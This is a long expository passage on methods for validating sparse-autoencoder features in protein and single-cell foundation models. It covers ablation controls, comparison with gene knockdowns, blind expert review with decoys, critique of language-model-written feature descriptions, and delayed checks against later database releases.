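Comparing the effects of removing two features can be a stricter test than comparing their directions. In the earlier metal example, the directions of the general feature and the zinc feature were close enough to count as a match. But ablating the zinc feature changes nothing at iron-sulfur or calcium sites. If the later layers responded in proportion to each change, the difference between the two features' effects would be 91% of the general feature's effect, and the pair would clearly fail the test.

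### The specificity ratio and its controls

A large effect means little on its own, because many changes to a network's activity will disturb its output. Researchers therefore ask whether the effect is concentrated where the feature's label predicts. For a feature labelled "cell division", they would compare the outputs for cell-division genes with all the others:

specificity = |Δ target| / |Δ other|

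Here Δ target is the average change in the outputs that the label predicts, and Δ other is the average change in the other outputs. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) uses a similar ratio in a small artificial network whose true features are known, and treats a ratio near 1 as indistinguishable from general damage.

Increases and decreases in off-target scores can cancel out when they are averaged. Suppose an ablation raises the scores of 1,000 unrelated genes by 0.5 and lowers those of another 1,000 by 0.5. The average change is zero, so the ratio is infinite, even though the ablation affected 2,000 unrelated genes. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* avoids this by averaging the absolute sizes of the off-target changes.

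A ratio above 1 also needs a control, such as edits of the same size along random directions. Jedryszek and colleagues used 19 random directions in their steering experiments on Boltz-1. If the tested direction were no different from the random ones, it would have a 1 in 20 chance of producing the largest effect.

Random directions are a fairly weak control because the network probably doesn't use them. A better control is to ablate other features from the same dictionary that are about as strong and fire about as often, since removing a stronger feature changes the activity more and removing one that fires more often changes it in more places.

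*Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) tests features of Gemma 2 that fire on a single token, which is a word or part of one. It compares the effect of removing each feature with that of removing five random others of similar strength at the same positions. Removing single-token features damaged the output more, with a difference of 0.56 to 0.70 on a scale where 0 means no tendency either way and 1 means that removing them always did more damage. Among the weakest quarter, the difference was still 0.27 to 0.43, so strength alone doesn't explain it.

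### When ablation has no effect

If removing a feature changes nothing, the network may still use the same information in another form. Jedryszek and colleagues edited Boltz-1 along the directions their probes had learned. Adding the helix direction raised the share of helix residues in the predicted structures by 0.039 more than a random direction did, and adding the direction for coil (residues in neither a helix nor a strand) raised the coil share by 0.061. But removing either direction changed the corresponding share by at most 0.004.

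The researchers then tried a stronger edit that equalized the average activity of helix, strand and coil residues within each protein. The overall helix and coil content still barely changed. However, a more flexible classifier could partly recover the labels after a similar edit. Its AUROC for helices fell from 0.940 to 0.652, which is well above chance. The experiment therefore does not show whether Boltz-1 needs this information.

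Removing several features together can reveal backups. If either of two features is enough for a task, removing one does little, and removing both does more than the sum of the separate effects. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, removed Geneformer features in eight groups of three. Across all groups, the joint effect exceeded the sum of the separate effects in only 7 of 5,000 cases. For features from the same pathway, it averaged 59% of the sum.

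Kendiukhov calls this redundancy, but this kind of redundancy wouldn't hide a feature's importance. The features in each group came from layers 0, 5 and 11, so they may lie on a single path through the network. If so, removing the earliest would already weaken the others, and removing those too would add little.

A feature can also match a concept well but be the wrong place to intervene. The strand direction in Boltz-1 identified strand residues with an F1 of 0.78, yet intervening on it at the standard strength did not raise strand content by more than 0.003 at any of 13 layers. Jedryszek and colleagues suggest that Boltz-1 stores the pairing of strands in a separate representation of residue pairs, which edits to the single-residue representation can't affect.

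In other cases, the edit itself breaks the prediction. Control edits to the part of Boltz-1 that generates atomic coordinates displaced the structures by a median of 7.9 to 10.8 ångströms, so the researchers drew no conclusions from ablations there.

### Whether the model uses a feature and whether it is true

Even a well-controlled ablation shows only whether the network uses a feature, not whether the feature tracks something true of the world. Suppose a tumour-detecting network has a feature for one hospital's stain, and most slides from that hospital contain tumours. Ablating the feature would lower the tumour predictions for those slides, possibly with a high specificity ratio, even though the feature is a dataset artifact. Conversely, a feature can track a real pattern that the later layers don't use because it doesn't help with the task.

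A feature can contribute to a correct prediction when its label doesn't describe the input. In *Mechanistic evidence that motif-gated domain recognition drives contact prediction*, Nainani, Reimer and colleagues studied how ESM-2 predicts which amino acids touch in a folded protein. For the enzyme MetXA, revealing two more amino acids to the model raised the contact score from 0.02 to 0.58. The researchers then ran the model with those two amino acids revealed, but set chosen features to the values they had when the two were hidden. If the score fell, the model had relied on those features.

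In layer 8, just 11 activations, each of one feature at one position, were enough to keep the score at 70% of its full value. One was of a feature for a domain that MetXA has, and four were of features for domains it lacks, such as transketolase. Disabling those four removed 38% of the part of the score that this layer's features had to account for, and disabling the one for the domain MetXA has removed 9.5%, so on average each incorrect domain mattered about as much as the correct one.

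Nainani and colleagues suggest that ESM-2 compares related folds. The labels may also be too narrow, since they came from the 20 proteins that activated each feature most strongly. In either case, a specificity ratio based on the transketolase label would not have measured what the feature does in MetXA.

### Ablating annotated features in Geneformer and scGPT

Kendiukhov's study of Geneformer and scGPT uses ablation to test which features the networks use, and real gene knockdowns to test whether Geneformer has learned how genes regulate one another. In Geneformer, Kendiukhov chose 50 richly annotated features from layer 11 and removed each one in 200 cells. The target genes were those that matched the feature's annotation. The median specificity ratio was 2.36. Thirty features (60%) had a ratio above 2, and six had one above 10.

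A high ratio does not always mean a large effect on the target scores. F2035, annotated as a negative regulator of cell differentiation, had a ratio of 114.5, mainly because the denominator was tiny. Removing it changed the target scores by an average of −0.208 and the other scores by only +0.002. Removing F1023, a feature for the mitotic spindle, changed the target scores much more, by −2.799, but its ratio was only 7.6. F4516 has the same annotation as F1023, yet removing it raised the target scores by 0.672.

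Kendiukhov also reports that the average target change across the 50 features was 23 times the average change elsewhere (−0.116 versus −0.005). But F1023 alone accounts for almost half of the target average, and positive and negative changes partly cancel in the average for changes elsewhere. The median ratio is a better summary, though the individual ratios also use signed averages.

The study reports no comparison with random directions or matched features. A ratio above 1 is to be expected even if the feature has no special role. A feature's annotation comes from the genes on which it is strongest, so many of those genes will be targets. Ablation removes the most activity at those genes and has no direct effect where the feature is inactive. Ablating another feature that fires equally strongly on the same genes would show how much of the 2.36 ratio comes from this overlap.

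In scGPT, 50 features from layer 7 had a median ratio of 0.98, and none exceeded 2. Kendiukhov attributes this to the input, in which every gene had the value 1.0 because the original expression values were no longer available. The explanation is plausible, because scGPT takes expression values directly as input and no real cell has all its genes equally active, but confirming it would require repeating the test with real values.

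The ablation method may also have contributed. Kendiukhov replaced the activity with the dictionary's reconstruction. If the comparison run used the original activity, reconstruction errors would have affected target genes and other genes alike, pushing the ratio towards 1. Such errors would probably be larger on artificial inputs.

### Comparing features with real gene knockdowns

CRISPRi is a technique that silences a chosen gene in living cells. Kendiukhov used data from an existing CRISPRi experiment on K562 cells and ran 20 cells from each of 100 knockdowns through Geneformer. For 92 of the knockdowns, at least one feature in layer 11 changed significantly compared with unmodified cells, and the average was about 2.5 features per knockdown. Geneformer's activity therefore reflects that something in the cell has changed.

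Forty-eight of the silenced genes encode transcription factors, proteins that switch other genes on or off. TRRUST lists known targets for each. If Geneformer had learned which genes a factor regulates, silencing the factor should change features whose top genes include those targets. This happened for only 3 of the 48 factors. If each test had a false-positive rate of 5%, we would expect 2.4 positive results by chance.

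The dictionary was trained on K562 cells alone, so it might have lacked features for many transcription factors. Kendiukhov therefore retrained it on a mixture of K562 and cells from immune, kidney and lung tissue. The number of transcription factors with a match rose from three to five out of 48, but the five included none of the original three, which suggests that many of these matches were accidental.

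Kendiukhov concludes that the limitation lies in Geneformer rather than in the dictionary. Retraining makes the choice of training cells a less likely explanation, but the knockdowns still came from K562. Knocking down a transcription factor that does little in those cells would produce no specific response, however well Geneformer encoded its targets.

TRRUST is also incomplete, as Kendiukhov acknowledges. Suppose a factor regulates 200 of 10,000 genes, but TRRUST lists only 20 of them. Silencing the factor changes features that have 50 top genes between them, and 20 of those are true targets. On average, TRRUST will list two of these 20 targets, which is enough for a significant result. But nearly 40% of the time it will list fewer than two, and the response will count as non-specific.

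Gaps of this size would hide many real responses but still leave about 60% visible, compared with the 6% that Kendiukhov found. Missing targets could explain the whole result only if the list were much sparser or the features overlapped less with the true targets.

*Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (Kendiukhov, 2026) reports a larger comparison, made by ablating well-annotated features and recording which features in later layers changed. Some of the links resemble textbook biology. For example, removing a DNA repair feature in Geneformer's first layer weakened a DNA damage response feature in the next.

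Kendiukhov then converted the links into predictions about pairs of genes and compared 282,250 of them with the results of gene knockdowns in K562 cells. The predicted direction of change was correct for 56.4% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. The correlation between the predicted and measured size of the change was only 0.038. For 36 of 599 silenced genes, the predicted targets were enriched for genes that responded, but about 30 would be expected by chance. Predictions that Geneformer and scGPT shared were hardly better, with 57.3% correct.

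The ablations may describe the networks' internal links correctly, but those links were a poor guide to what happens in cells. The conversion may be part of the problem. It used each feature's top ten genes, and a link between two features need not hold for every pair of their genes. Kendiukhov attributes the mismatch to the networks having learned *co-expression*, meaning which genes tend to be active together. Two genes that respond to the same signal rise and fall together even if silencing one has no effect on the other.

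### What the Geneformer study shows about unmatched features

All 50 Geneformer features in the specificity test had annotations. For the unannotated features, Kendiukhov relied on weaker evidence, checking whether they tend to fire at the same time as annotated ones. In the four layers tested, 95% to 98.5% of the unannotated features belonged to a module (a group of features that often fire together) that also contained annotated features.

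This is weak evidence, because each layer has only 6 to 12 modules, which together cover 96% to 99.5% of all features. Almost any feature would pass, as Kendiukhov acknowledges. The few exceptions slightly support the opposite conclusion. Of the 274 features in the four layers that belong to no module, 236 are unannotated, although unannotated features make up only 47% of the total.

Kendiukhov also grouped the unannotated features by their top genes. Only 2–3% formed groups, and some of these represent familiar biology, such as ribosomal proteins. Features in those familiar groups are more likely to be unannotated because a label is missing or the matching rule is too strict than because they capture an unrecognised regularity.

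The specificity test included no unannotated features, but Kendiukhov's *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping* ablated them. It removed 4,065 features from layer 5, both annotated and unannotated, and counted how many features in three later layers changed. Eight of the 20 features with the most effects had no annotation. Kendiukhov presents this as evidence that earlier work missed the network's most central features, but 46% of the removed features were unannotated, so we would expect about nine in the top 20 by chance.

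The result suggests that unannotated features affect later layers about as much as annotated ones. This makes it less likely that most unannotated features are idle by-products of the dictionary. However, the study didn't match features for strength or frequency, which could explain some of the differences in the counts. We also can't infer what a feature represents from the fact that it affects 1,900 others.

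### Making a prediction without a label

The specificity ratio requires a set of target genes, which an annotated feature gets from its label. An unmatched feature has no label, so the ratio's numerator is undefined. Using the feature's own top genes as targets would be circular, because ablation removes the most at those genes.

A researcher can instead derive a prediction from some of the feature's strongest examples and test it on others. The two sets should come from different protein families or cell types, because otherwise near-copies could appear in both. The researcher should specify which outputs will change, and in which direction, before looking at the second set.

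For f/8386, the hexapeptide helix feature, the examples would show a repeat with leucine, isoleucine or valine at the fourth position. The researcher could take new proteins with this repeat, hide the fourth amino acid of one turn, and ablate f/8386 in the neighbouring turns. The probability of those three amino acids at the hidden position should fall more than it does when the researcher ablates other features of equal strength and frequency.

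The feature is removed at one position and the effect is measured at another, so the removal can't produce the effect directly. A positive result would show that ESM-2 uses f/8386 to continue the repeat, but finding out what the repeat does for the protein would take new laboratory experiments.

Simon and Zou's glycine experiment tested a prediction of this kind. They had found three features that fire on every third amino acid in collagen-like regions, where glycine repeats at that interval. This suggested that activating the features on one glycine should make another glycine more likely three positions later. To test this, they used a short sequence with a glycine at position two and a hidden amino acid at position five, and raised all three features on the glycine alone.

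The predicted probability of glycine rose at the hidden position as well as at the edited one. In longer tests, the effect continued over several repeats and grew weaker with distance. Simon and Zou also steered three features that fire on glycine in general, and this changed the prediction only at the edited position. The spread along the sequence is therefore unlikely to result from just any push towards glycine.

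The regular spacing of the activations was enough to make the prediction, without a database label. But this result was easy to judge because biologists have long known the collagen repeat. It shows only that the features are sufficient to change the prediction. Ablating them in real collagen sequences would test whether ESM-2's prediction depends on them.

Nainani and colleagues based their interpretations on the two proteins they studied and each feature's strongest examples. They proposed, for instance, that one feature fires two positions before an isoleucine. To test the proposed short motifs, they examined where each feature fired most strongly in 10,000 other proteins, and all the motifs held up. This test looked only at the strongest activation in each protein, so it doesn't show how many suitable isoleucines the isoleucine feature misses. Of 23 features that they had linked to whole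 domains, 18 separated proteins with the domain from others of similar length with an AUROC of at least 0.95.

Predictions of this kind can also fail. In *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping*, Kendiukhov steered 14 Geneformer features that were more active in mature immune cells than in immature ones. Seven had no annotation, but given their link with maturity, amplifying them in immature cells should make the network's output more like that of mature cells. At five times their normal strength, only 5 of the 14 features shifted the output in this direction on average.

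The three features in the last layer, two of them unannotated, shifted every cell towards maturity, while all four in layer 11 shifted most cells away from it. Kendiukhov proposes that the earlier layers help to maintain an immature state. This would explain the pattern, but the proposal came after the results and needs testing on new features. The last layer's shift towards maturity is also less surprising than it seems, because there are no further layers between those features and the output. All the shifts were tiny, at most about 0.003 on a measure based on cosine similarity. The study reports no comparison with random directions, so it is unclear whether the shifts are larger than any edit of that size would produce.

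## What expert reviewers and machine-written descriptions can establish

Predictions of this kind start from a description of what the feature responds to, and an unmatched feature doesn't come with one. Researchers usually look at the proteins, cells or image patches that activate the feature most strongly and write the description themselves, or have a language model do it. Both researchers and language models can write a plausible description of almost any feature, so its value depends on how researchers test it.

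### Why the strongest examples mislead

Suppose a biologist looks at ten proteins that strongly activate a feature and considers 200 properties they might share, such as being secreted, binding a metal or containing a lot of proline. Assume the properties are independent and each applies to a fifth of all proteins. Even if the ten proteins were a random sample, there would be a 72% chance that at least one property applied to six or more of them. The biologist could then write "mostly secreted proteins" and dismiss the exceptions as noise.

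The strongest examples also give little information about the rest of a feature's activity. Goodfire's *ESM-C layer 60 manifolds* displays 24 features from a dictionary for Biohub's protein model ESMC as clouds of points. Each point is one amino acid, drawn with probability proportional to the square of the feature's strength there, so an amino acid with ten times the strength is a hundred times as likely to appear. Most of the clouds have a dense middle and a few arms, and the labels describe the arms. A label could describe every arm correctly and still leave most of the feature's ordinary activity unexplained.

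### A blind review

In a sound review, experts first receive three sets of examples: one where the feature is strongly active, one where it is weakly active, and one where it is inactive. The sets are labeled with neutral codes so the experts don't know which is which, and the experts write a rule that separates the sets. An expert who knew which set was strong would tend to look for what its examples had in common, without checking whether the inactive set had it too.

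The weak examples help reveal a rule that is too narrow. If a feature fires most strongly at zinc sites but also weakly at iron-sulfur sites, "binds zinc" will fit the strong examples but not the weak ones. The inactive examples reveal a rule that is too broad, but only if they closely resemble the active ones. For example, inactive kinases are needed to distinguish "fires on kinases" from "fires on the ATP-binding loop of one kinase subfamily", because randomly chosen inactive proteins are rarely kinases.

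The experts then apply their rules to new examples. If half of 20 new proteins activate the feature, someone guessing will get 15 or more right about 2% of the time. About two features in 100 would therefore pass by luck, so a large review needs a stricter threshold or a second round. The new examples should come from other protein families, or from other hospitals for tissue images, to exclude near-copies of the earlier ones.

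The chance level also depends on what the rule predicts. *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations* reports that features of the small ESM-2 fire on about 1% of the residues in a protein. Random guesses about which residues activate a feature therefore score about 0.01 on the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect. Labels for whole proteins reach a median F1 of about 0.5 by chance, so a rule that only predicts which proteins activate a feature can have an F1 of about 0.5 and contain almost no information.

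### Agreement and decoys

At least two experts should review each feature independently. The share of examples on which they agree can be high by chance, so researchers usually report Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two experts each mark a random 10% of the examples as active. They will agree on 82% of the examples, because both leave most of them unmarked, but kappa will be 0.

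It also helps to have the experts exchange rules. If the second expert does as well with the first expert's rule as the first did, the written rule captures the pattern. If only the first expert does well, they may have learned to see something the rule doesn't express.

Agreement among experts can't reveal a bias they share, such as a readiness to find a pattern in anything, so it helps to mix in decoys. A decoy might be a random direction in the same layer, or a real feature whose activation strengths the researchers have shuffled among the proteins. Decoys should fire about as often as the real features, or the experts might recognise them.

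Suppose experts find a rule that works for 60 of 100 real features and 20 of 100 decoys. Assume they find one for every coherent feature, and for incoherent features as often as for decoys. Then about half of the real features are coherent: (0.6 − 0.2)/(1 − 0.2) = 0.5. Without the decoys, the researchers would have reported that 60% were coherent.

Decoys with shuffled strengths show how often experts succeed when there is no pattern. Decoys made from random directions may well have a pattern, because similar proteins produce similar activity in the network and so tend to lie close together along any direction. If the experts do as well with random directions as with learned features, they are probably recognising families of similar proteins, and the dictionary has added little.

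Reviews like this are slow, so researchers increasingly use language models to write the descriptions. If two experts each spent half an hour on every feature in a dictionary of 16,384, their combined work would take about nine working years.

### Claude's descriptions of protein features

Simon and Zou had Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet describe 1,200 randomly chosen features of ESM-2. They divided each feature's range of strengths into ten equal bands. For each feature, they normally chose ten proteins whose peak strength fell in the top band, two from each lower band, and ten on which the feature was inactive. Claude received a table listing each protein's peak strength, the amino acids on which the feature fired, and the protein's Swiss-Prot metadata. It then wrote a detailed description of the feature and a one-sentence summary.

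Claude then received the metadata for a separate set of proteins with the same mix of activation strengths and used its description to predict how strongly each protein would activate the feature. The median correlation between its predictions and the actual activation strengths was 0.72.

This procedure meets several of the requirements above, because it includes weak and inactive examples and scores the description on new proteins. But the mix of examples makes a high correlation easier to reach. If each protein's strength is in the middle of its band, a prediction that only separates the ten strongest proteins from the rest has a correlation of 0.75 with the actual strengths. One that only separates the ten inactive proteins from the rest has a correlation of 0.71. A description could therefore score 0.72 without explaining the intermediate strengths, for example by only identifying the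 family the strongest proteins belong to.

The score is also based only on the feature's peak strength in each protein, so a description could name the right family, misidentify where in the protein the feature fires, and still score well.

### What the metadata does to the score

The metadata can turn the test into a comparison of two texts, the feature's description and the protein's record, although it can't reveal the answer by itself because the record contains nothing about the feature. Simon and Zou mention that Claude's description of f/9046 emphasises UDP-dependent glycosyltransferases. Most of the proteins that activate this feature have only text evidence of that function. Claude could predict a high strength for any protein whose record mentions such an enzyme, without recognising anything in its sequence.

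A high score therefore shows that the Swiss-Prot records contain enough information to predict the feature. This makes the description useful, but suggests that the feature follows something biologists have already written down. A description of a feature that follows an unrecognised regularity would more likely score poorly, unless that regularity coincided with a known family.

Claude correctly identified feature f/8386 as the hexapeptide helix, but its predictions were less accurate than for two other features that Simon and Zou show. They suggest that this is because the helix occurs in proteins with many different functions. If so, a correct description scored lower because a protein's recorded function is a poor guide to whether it contains the helix.

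Simon and Zou also compared the accuracy of each description with how well the feature matched a Swiss-Prot concept. The correlation was only 0.11, so the match explained about 1% of the variation in accuracy. They think this suggests that a language model can describe features whether or not they fit an annotation. That seems right, but the unmatched features may still represent known concepts. Simon and Zou matched features to annotations that they could assign to particular residues, while Claude could also read the free text. Many unmatched features may be easy to describe because their concept is in the text but not in the list of 433 concepts.

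Two further comparisons would help. In the first, Claude would predict how strongly the feature fires from the sequence or structure alone, with the protein's name and function hidden. In the second, it would get the metadata and the description of a different feature that fires on the same family. If the wrong description worked nearly as well as the right one, the score would mostly reflect knowledge of the family.

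The 0.72 also doesn't apply to rare features. Simon and Zou excluded any feature if they found fewer than 20 proteins whose peak activation fell in the top three bands. A feature that fires strongly in only a dozen of the 50,000 Swiss-Prot proteins they searched would have no score, though it might be the kind of feature that curators have overlooked.

### The ESMC dictionary

The largest set of machine-written descriptions is for features of ESMC, which Biohub (2026) released in May after training it on about 2.8 billion protein sequences. The descriptions cover the main dictionary of 16,384 features, from layer 60 of the largest model. Biohub's *ESM Atlas* lists how strongly these features activate on about 6.8 billion proteins and groups the proteins into 7.7 million clusters by the features they share. In its announcement of the webinar *ESMC Interpretability and the ESM Atlas*, Biohub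 promises to show how features can be used to find functional relatives of a protein that has no database annotations. An error in one description could therefore affect how millions of proteins are interpreted.

*Language Modeling Materializes a World Model of Protein Biology*, Yoo's slides about the Biohub preprint of the same name, outlines how the descriptions were written. Several agents based on the language model GPT-5 examined the Swiss-Prot proteins that activated a feature most strongly, along with the proteins' secondary structure and functional annotations. The agents repeatedly proposed, tested and revised a description. They used several splits of the data and held some proteins back, so that a description had to work on proteins they had not used to write it.

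Testing descriptions on held-out proteins guards against descriptions that fit only a few examples. It doesn't remove the problem with metadata, because the held-out proteins also come from Swiss-Prot. Biohub's table of descriptions, *ESMC SAE Features*, has 13 columns, including a summary, a category and the proteins that activate the feature most, but no accuracy score, so users can't distinguish a description that passed its tests easily from one that barely passed.

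Hu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC*, call the descriptions "largely accurate" but did not test them. They trained a classifier to predict the type of reaction an enzyme catalyses, and it chose the right one of 161 subclasses for 78.9% of test proteins. The classifier used only which features were active, not their descriptions, so shuffling all 16,384 descriptions would not have changed its accuracy.

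Hu and colleagues looked up the features that best distinguished the main enzyme classes, and the descriptions agreed with textbook biochemistry. For hydrolases, for example, the description of the top feature mentions the arrangement of catalytic amino acids that many of these enzymes share. Descriptions shuffled among the features would rarely have agreed so well, so this is some evidence that the text is accurate for familiar enzymes. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the descriptions may contain errors and recommend that experts curate the most important ones.

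### Almost every feature has a familiar description

Biohub's *A world model of protein biology* describes agents that map features "onto known biology from protein databases". Hu and colleagues list eleven categories that reflect this, such as ligand-binding sites and structural motifs. Together, the eleven contain 16,113 of the 16,384 features. Even if the other 271 were all in a category for unknown patterns, they would make up only 1.7% of the dictionary. In InterPLM, by contrast, Swiss-Prot concepts labelled less than 20% of the features across layers.

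Part of the difference must come from the method, because a free description can fit a feature that no fixed list covers. ESMC is also much larger than the small ESM-2 and may have learned more concepts that biologists can name. But agents that look for known biology tend to describe a new pattern as a variant of something familiar. A familiar category in this table is therefore weak evidence that a feature represents known biology, and the 1.7% is not an estimate of how many features are new.

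The description of feature 9 combines quite different things: collagen repeats, helices that cross membranes, and stretches rich in proline or glycine. The dictionary may have merged several concepts in one feature, or the agents may have kept adding cases until the description covered all their examples. In the table, the feature is active in 50.7 million proteins, about a quarter of UniRef90, a database that groups near-identical sequences. That is far more than could contain collagen repeats. The feature's maximum strength is 8.4, close to the lowest maximum in the table (7.8). So the collagen examples are a small and not very strong part of the feature's activity.

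Feature 1's summary may have a different weakness, which is that it may be based mostly on proteins that activate the feature weakly. According to the summary, the feature responds mainly to flexible segments of secreted and cell-surface proteins, but also to a minority of lipid-binding proteins that can be inside the cell. Its highest activation is 18.8 in UniRef90, but in Swiss-Prot the highest is 12.9 and the fourth highest is only 7.8. If the agents worked from Swiss-Prot proteins, most of their examples activated the feature at less than half its highest strength. The proteins that activate it most are outside this curated database, where we would also expect to find patterns that biologists have not recognised.

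The table does contain what an outside reviewer would need for a better test, because it lists the ten features whose directions are most similar to each feature's. For example, feature 9 and feature 7, which fires on every seventh residue of long coiled coils (helices wound around each other), are on each other's lists. Reviewers could mix a feature's examples with those of its neighbours, then use the feature's description to pick out its own. This is much harder than separating the active proteins from random ones, and a vague description would fail.

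Errors may also build up when a second language model relies on the descriptions. In Benchling's interview *Behind the Model*, ESMC's lead developer, Sal Candido, says that agents can make "pretty good hypotheses" about uncharacterised proteins from the descriptions of their active features. He adds that the preprint doesn't examine this in detail. If a description is wrong, the agent can still use it to produce a convincing account of the protein's function, and readers can't easily spot the error.

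### A tumour feature that pathologists learned to recognise

Experts can also learn a concept from a network and then use it without the network. Wulczyn and colleagues reported the first part of such a study in *Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning* (2021). They trained a network to predict survival from tissue slides of 3,652 patients with stage II or III disease. In two validation sets of 1,239 and 738 patients, it predicted five-year survival with AUROCs of 0.70 and 0.69.

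To find out what the network relied on, Wulczyn and colleagues grouped image patches by visual similarity, using the internal representations of a second network. These groups serve the same purpose here as directions in a dictionary. The groups explained 73–80% of the variance in the predicted risk, compared with 18% for established variables such as tumour grade. The group most strongly associated with high risk showed clusters of poorly differentiated tumour cells next to fat. Annotators could identify this *tumour adipose feature* with 87.0% to 95.5% accuracy.

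In *Pathologist Validation of a Machine Learning–Derived Feature for Colon Cancer Risk Stratification* (2023), L'Imperio and colleagues then tested whether pathologists could use the feature. Two pathologists examined the slides of 258 consecutive patients at a different institution, the University of Milano-Bicocca. They found the feature in 120 patients, and it was widespread in 63 of them. After adjustment for tumour stage, the death rate of patients with the feature was 1.55 times that of patients without it (95% confidence interval 1.07 to 2.25). For patients in whom it was widespread, the ratio was 1.87 (1.23 to 2.85).

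In 90% of cases, the pathologists agreed on whether the feature was widespread, with a kappa of 0.69. These figures imply that they would have agreed in about 68% of cases by chance, so the 90% is less impressive than it seems, but they clearly saw the same thing.

This is much stronger evidence than a plausible description. The pathologists judged the tissue by eye, and all the patients came from one institution, so a difference in staining between hospitals can't explain the association with survival. The feature may still partly reflect something pathologists already measure. A bowel tumour usually has to grow through the muscle of the bowel wall to reach much fat, so the feature could indicate how far the tumour has spread. Adjusting for stage reduces this concern, but two stage II tumours can still differ in depth. Pathologists already knew about poorly differentiated tumour cells, but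 they learned from the network that the combination with fat is worth recording.

### Chess concepts from AlphaZero

AlphaZero is a chess program that learned by playing against itself, without studying human games. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut and colleagues looked for concepts in its network that could be new to the best human players. For a given position, they compared AlphaZero's preferred line of play with worse alternatives and searched for directions in the network's internal activity that separated the two.

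They then filtered the concepts for teachability and novelty. A concept counted as teachable if a weaker version of the network improved on new positions after training on positions that illustrated the concept. It counted as novel if it fit representations from AlphaZero's own games better than representations from human games.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, tested the remaining concepts. They first solved puzzles that illustrated a concept, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concept. All four did better on the new puzzles.

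The result is encouraging but preliminary. If each player were equally likely to improve or get worse by chance, all four would improve one time in 16. The study also had no group that solved both sets of puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's solutions, so it can't rule out that some of the improvement came from practice with such unusual positions. A comparison group that studied AlphaZero's solutions to puzzles for other concepts would show how much the particular concept contributed.

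The players learned from examples and received no written rule. This matters for unmatched features because a review that scored only written rules would have missed anything the players learned but couldn't express.

### Coherent artifacts and patterns without words

In both studies, the experts' judgement could be checked against more than their agreement with each other. The colon cancer study could use patient survival, and the chess study could use chess programs' evaluations of moves. A protein feature usually has no such check, so a successful review shows that the feature is coherent and that people can learn it, but not that it matters in biology.

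An artifact can pass every step of the review. Suppose a feature fires on slides with one hospital's slightly purple stain. Experts could separate the coded sets, write the rule "purple background", apply it to new slides with near-perfect agreement and reject all the decoys. If the slides that activated the feature also contained more tumours, the experts might instead write a rule about tumour cells, and it could work fairly well.

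Expert reviewers can also miss a real pattern because of how researchers display the examples. Suppose a feature activates when two residues far apart in the sequence have opposite charges and touch in the folded protein. The proteins might belong to different families and have different functions, and the active residue would not look special in any one sequence. Experts who saw only sequences and protein names would probably miss the rule, but they might find it quickly if they saw the folded structures with the charges marked.

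Adams et al. provide visualisation tools for predictive features with no known function, which help with this problem. Reviewers could also start without a rule, study labelled examples as the grandmasters did, and try to sort new ones. If they sort well but can't explain how, the feature is still learnable, and researchers can look for the cue by changing one property of the examples at a time.

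## Testing predictions against later database releases

Later database releases can provide the outside check that expert reviews of protein features usually lack. Curators keep adding annotations, so researchers can record which proteins a feature marks today and, in a few years, look up what biologists have learned about them.

### Freezing the database and waiting

Researchers start from one release of the database, at a time called t0, and choose the annotation that the feature predicts, such as "binds zinc". They list the proteins on which the feature fires but which lack this annotation. They also list control proteins, which lack it too and are similar in other respects, but on which the feature is silent. They fix both lists, and the date t1 of a later release, in advance. At t1 they count how many proteins on each list have gained the annotation and calculate the *lift*:

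lift = share of predictions confirmed / share of controls confirmed

Suppose, for illustration, that 12 of 200 predictions gain the annotation, compared with 2 of 200 controls. The shares are 6% and 1%, so the lift is 6. If the feature carried no information, each of the 14 confirmations would be equally likely to fall on either list, and 12 or more would be predictions only about 0.6% of the time. But with only two confirmed controls, the lift is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.4 to 26.

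The other 188 predictions remain undecided, because it may be that nobody has studied those proteins. The confirmed share is the product of two quantities:

confirmed share = share of the list for which the annotation is true × share of those true annotations recorded by t1

If curators record 8% of the true annotations by t1, then 6% of the predictions being confirmed means that 75% are true, and 1% of the controls being confirmed means that 12.5% are true. Researchers rarely know the recording rate, but it cancels out of the lift if it is the same for predictions and controls. They therefore match the two lists on species, number of publications and number of existing annotations. Matching on similarity to proteins that already have the annotation also makes sense, because otherwise an ordinary sequence search might achieve the same lift.

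### CAFA's waiting period

The method comes from research on predicting protein function. The Critical Assessment of Functional Annotation (CAFA) is a challenge in which research groups predict Gene Ontology terms for proteins. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *The CAFA challenge reports improved protein function prediction*, trace its time-delayed scoring to the first round in 2010–2011. The organisers released proteins without experimentally verified annotations, closed submissions, and then waited for some of the proteins to gain such annotations.

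*An expanded evaluation of protein function prediction methods* (Jiang, Oron and colleagues, 2016) describes the second round. The organisers released 100,816 sequences from 27 species in September 2013 and closed submissions in January 2014 (t0). In September 2014 (t1), they evaluated 126 methods from 56 groups on the 3,681 benchmark proteins they had by then.

That benchmark contains only 3.7% of the sequences. At the same rate, about 7 of the 200 predictions in the illustration would gain any usable annotation in eight months, and most of those annotations would probably concern something other than zinc. Getting twelve confirmations of one specific annotation would require waiting longer or starting with more predictions.

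Jiang and colleagues scored each method by comparing the terms it predicted for each protein with the terms curators had added. They averaged precision and recall over the proteins and reported the highest F1 across confidence thresholds. The best methods scored around 0.6 for molecular function and slightly below 0.4 for biological process. For the part of the cell where a protein acts, they did no better than a naive baseline that gives every protein the same common terms. This baseline scores well because very general terms such as "organelle" are correct for many proteins. Lift largely avoids this problem because the controls also often gain general terms.

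Jiang and colleagues also scored individual terms by how well each method ranked proteins for that term. This is closer to testing a feature, which usually makes the same prediction about many proteins. They could do this only for terms that at least ten proteins had gained, so eight months may be too short to test a rare function.

### Scoring the database's own predictions

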